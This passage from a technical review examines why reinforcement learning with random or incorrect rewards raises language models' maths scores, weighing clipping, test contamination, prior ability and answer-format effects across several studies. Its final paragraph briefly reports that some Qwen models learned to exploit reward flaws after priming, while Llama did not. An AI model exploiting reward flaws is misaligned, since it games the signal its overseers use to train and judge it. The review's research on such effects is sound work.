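| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | 18.6% |

A recipe that strengthens behaviors the base model already has could look excellent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and harmful on Qwen2.5-7B, even though the two models have the same developer and the same number of parameters.

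### Whether clipping does the amplifying

Random rewards are unrelated to the responses, so without clipping their expected update is zero. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping breaks this balance, and in the 2026 revision of their paper it became the main explanation. Let μ be the average advantage when negative advantages count as zero. The expected push on a token with probability ratio ρ is then

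$$\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho\ \text{ if }\rho<1-\varepsilon,\qquad 0\ \text{ if }1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le1+\varepsilon,\qquad -\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho\ \text{ if }\rho>1+\varepsilon$$

Between the clipping limits, updates with positive and negative advantages cancel. Above the upper limit, clipping removes the updates with positive advantages, so the remaining negative ones push the token's probability back down. Below the lower limit, the reverse happens.

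Clipping pushes a rare token back down after a small rise, but it can only push up a token that starts out very likely, because that token can never reach its upper limit. Over many updates, the model should therefore concentrate on what it already tended to write.

To test this, Shao and colleagues trained without clipping in three ways. They removed it from the loss, or changed either of two batch sizes so that each batch of responses gave only one update. None of these produced a reliable gain. But the runs with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, so those models had less opportunity to change. The runs that removed clipping from the loss were erratic, and some reached high accuracy by chance.

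Chen and colleagues reject the explanation because they derive an upper bound on clipping's contribution to the update and conclude that it is too small to be a meaningful learning signal. This argument is weaker than it looks, because small pushes in a constant direction add up while random pushes mostly cancel. Shao and colleagues' setup makes about 2,400 updates in 300 steps, so a constant push 2% as large as the random part of each update would move the model about as far as the randomness does.

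A better objection comes from their experiments, in which a Llama model improved by 11 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and no clipping (see the discussion of entropy). Such gains therefore don't require clipping, though it may make them more likely on some models.

### Memorised test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination, which means that test problems were in the pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the model continued it word for word. These are the results, in per cent:

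| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of each one, which is very strong evidence that it had seen many of them before. Random rewards also help much more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025, which is consistent with this explanation.

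Whether contamination causes the gains is a separate question. To answer it, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, training on 700 of each kind and testing on 300. Many answers are long decimals that a model rarely gets exactly right, so they replaced the right-or-wrong reward with

$$r=1-0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1)-0.5\,\min\Big(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\Big)$$

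where a is the model's answer, b is the right one and ε is a tiny constant. If the right answer is 100, for example, an answer of 100.2 earns about 0.90 and an answer of 105 earns about 0.48.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance. But besides being unseen, the new problems differ from MATH-500 in requiring precise calculation, which a change of style or format can hardly improve. The experiment therefore shows that random rewards don't teach long arithmetic, but not whether they would help on unseen problems that resemble MATH-500.

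In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation inside the model. Training with incorrect rewards made the answers to MATH-500 problems more predictable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B but the full text less predictable. Llama and OLMo did not show this split. Copying internal activations from the trained model into the original reproduced much of the accuracy gain. The model appeared to retrieve the answer in layers 18 to 20, and scaling certain neurons there strengthened or weakened the effect.

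However, Yan and colleagues treated every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked, so they would also count a question as memorised if the model could already solve it but had answered in an unreadable format. They chose Minerva Math as one of their two contaminated tests because its scores changed so much, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of the test's problems in the experiment by Wu, Zhang and colleagues. Unless the model had memorised the answers without the exact wording, the large change on Minerva Math is evidence that random and incorrect rewards can raise scores without contamination.

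Contamination matters for newer sweeps too. Yan and colleagues found the same memorisation pattern in Qwen3-8B. Liu, Liu and colleagues used that model, among others, in *Tricks or Traps?*, and their tests included MATH-500. Contamination doesn't necessarily favour one recipe over another, since all recipes start with the same memorised answers, but it would distort the ranking if some recipes made the model recall those answers more reliably than others did.

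### Gains outside Qwen

Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families and conclude that contamination of Qwen-Math can't fully explain such gains. QwQ is weak evidence for this, because the Qwen team made it too. The Llama model is better evidence, but it was distilled from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, so it is very different from the Llama models that didn't improve in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

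Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models write fewer wrong responses, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. This explains why training with random rewards would do less harm to a strong model, but any improvement must still come from something else, such as habits like those that Shao and colleagues describe.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the quality of the responses is enough to explain the difference. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters. One came from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens. The other had seen 5 billion more tokens from mid-training, a stage with more carefully selected data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses to synthetic arithmetic problems. Mao and colleagues then trained both checkpoints on each set, with identical random rewards,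 in 16 runs per combination:

| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

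The mid-training checkpoint gained more from both sets. Since the responses and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the model being trained. Better responses also helped both checkpoints, so Chen and colleagues' account may still be part of the explanation.

Gains were uneven across runs, which the averages don't show. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 must have gained only about 0.4 points on average. Without that run, the two checkpoints would have benefited almost equally from the first set of responses. The fourth row is more reliable, because its average gain is still about 11.7 points without the best run.

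Ordinary training, in which the model writes new responses as it learns, was just as uneven. With random rewards, the mid-training checkpoint gained 26.8 points on average over eight runs. Four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four can have gained at most a little on average. Over twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. If half of all runs improve sharply and the rest don't, two runs of the same recipe will have different outcomes half the time, so a comparison with one run per recipe can't show which recipe is better.

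Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model can't have recalled memorised solutions to meaningless questions, so contamination is not a plausible explanation. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce correct answers more reliably, without gaining new knowledge.

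The results with correct rewards matter more for ordinary ablations. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%, so a model's starting score is a poor guide to how much RL can improve it. ScaleRL's ablations may therefore apply well to models already trained on worked solutions but less well to a model straight from pretraining.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, treats the cause of the random-reward gains as an open question. The explanations are partly compatible, since a model can bring both memorised answers and useful habits from pretraining. The evidence against any single cause is now fairly strong. Random rewards can help without clipping and on synthetic problems, but they rarely help a model that has nothing useful to amplify.

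### How well the model fits the task

If prior ability is what matters, a model's family is less important than how good the model already is at the task. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths and logic. It measured the fit between model and task by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, so pass@k can reveal ability that a single attempt usually misses.

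They used DAPO and trained on maths problems for the maths tests and on logic puzzles for the logic tests. Operation and Counterfactual are two kinds of logic problem that neither model could complete from a partial prompt. These are the scores, in per cent:

| Model and test | Fit | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | Strong, possibly contaminated | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
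| Qwen, Operation | Strong | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | Strong | 17.2 | 30.8 | 79.6 |
| Llama, Operation | Strong | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama, Counterfactual | Strong | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.8 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | Weak | 1.5 | 10.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen, BBH | Weak | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | Weak | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama, SynLogic | Weak | 0.8 | 0.0 | 21.0 |

Correct rewards improved every score in the table. Random rewards helped mainly where the fit between model and task was strong, including on uncontaminated problems. Qwen's gain of 26.4 points on Operation is far too large to be sampling noise. But random rewards also raised Qwen's SynLogic score by 8.7 points despite a weak fit, and they barely changed Llama's Counterfactual score despite a strong one, perhaps because Llama had little room to improve.

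Wu, Wang and colleagues found the same dependence for other surprising shortcuts, such as training on a single example or learning only from wrong answers. The argument that a few components are enough may also hold only for some models and tasks. JustRL, for instance, trained models that could already reason well about maths and tested them on maths. A plain recipe may be enough there because the model needs little from training, and the omitted components might matter on tasks the model rarely solves. No experiment here tests that directly, but repeating the JustRL comparison on unfamiliar logic puzzles would.

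When a model has a high pass@k, some of its apparent fit to the task could be a formatting problem. For example, a model that can solve every problem but writes its answer in the required format only a fifth of the time would score 20% on one attempt and 83% on eight.

### Learning where to put the answer

A scoring program can mark an answer correct only if it can extract that answer from the response. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems, but the program can extract an answer from only 70% of its responses. If extraction succeeds equally often for right and wrong answers, measured accuracy is 42%. Training that raises the extraction rate to 95% would raise measured accuracy to 57%, even if the model still solved only 60% of the problems.

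Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of a reported RL gain comes from answer format. Lyu scored the same outputs from released models, before and after RL, first with answer-reading programs from public code and then with a program that finds a stated answer anywhere in the response. The format gain is the first measured gain minus the second. On 500 science questions from ARC-Challenge, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points from RL when scored by a program that looks only in the answer box, but 9.8 points when scored by Lyu's program. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain.

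Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests outside maths, the reported gain averaged 22.5 points, while answers improved by an average of 4.0 points. Format accounted for 82% of the reported gain (95% interval 77% to 87%). That share was 77% when language models, rather than Lyu's program, read the responses, and 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for a boxed answer.

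The 82% figure doesn't apply to maths tests. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the models already boxed nearly all of their readable answers before RL, and the format gain was close to zero when scored by programs that read only the box. The format gain was also close to zero for a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with another recipe. Three of the four pairs used to calculate the 82% were Qwen models, so the share might be quite different for other base models.

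Maths scores can still rise because a model learns to finish its answers, and Lyu's method counts that rise as a real gain. Shao and colleagues could read only 78.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial responses to MATH-500. If the rest had been readable and equally accurate, the score would have been 62.6% instead of 49.4%. That difference of 13.2 points is close to the 13.8-point gain they got from rewarding format alone.

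The best prompt in the comparison didn't produce the most readable answers, so readability isn't the only factor. Adding a paragraph of meaningless Latin filler text raised the untrained model's accuracy by 19.4 points to 68.8%, with 84.1% of responses readable. A prompt with detailed formatting instructions made 93.1% of responses readable, but accuracy was 61.6%. The gain from the filler text was almost as large as the gain from 300 steps of training with random rewards.

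Other groups found similar problems with starting scores. Wu, Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without its chat template, and that the apparent gains from RL mostly brought it up to the score it already reached without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular RL papers with official or standardised results. Most had reported starting scores that were far too low, and in several cases the trained model was worse than the original when properly tested.

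An understated starting score exaggerates the benefit of RL, but it doesn't necessarily favour one recipe over another, since both start from the same model. It can distort the comparison if one recipe teaches the format faster. Suppose two recipes have made 95% and 85% of responses readable by the time a short ablation ends. The model in the example above would score 57% with the first and 51% with the second, although it solves equally many problems with both. Researchers can check for this with little effort by plotting the readable share alongside accuracy and scoring the stored responses with a second program.

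### Tasks and measures beyond maths accuracy

The same model can respond very differently to RL on different tasks. Mao and colleagues used correct rewards to train an OLMo-2 checkpoint that had been pretrained on 462 billion tokens. It reached 97.5% on a task of looking up invented facts, but only 8.5% on synthetic arithmetic. An ablation on the arithmetic task at that checkpoint would probably show no effect from any component, because the model can't yet learn the task.

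Agent tasks differ from maths in ways that affect the choice of recipe. A search agent may issue several queries, read the results and answer, then receive a single reward. If it finds the right documents but misreads the last one, GRPO gives the good queries the same negative advantage as the final mistake. A value model could in principle credit each step separately, so it may be more useful for agents than for short maths problems, but the ScaleRL sweep did not test one.

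Some conclusions from maths experiments look doubtful for agents and search. Not dividing by a standard deviation worked best in the information-retrieval experiment, and *GUI-Libra*'s agents got worse without a KL penalty, which large maths runs have omitted. Each of these results comes from a single set-up, so they justify repeating ablations on the intended task, but not adopting separate rules for agents.

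Accuracy can also miss effects that matter to users. In one case, group division kept a model from adjusting how often it abstained to match the user's confidence target. Accuracy can also miss a model's tendency to exploit flaws in the reward, which varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to exploit such a flaw even after priming, while Qwen models of similar size did. An ablation of a safeguard against reward hacking could therefore find a large benefit on Qwen but none on Llama, because Llama had no reward hacking to prevent.
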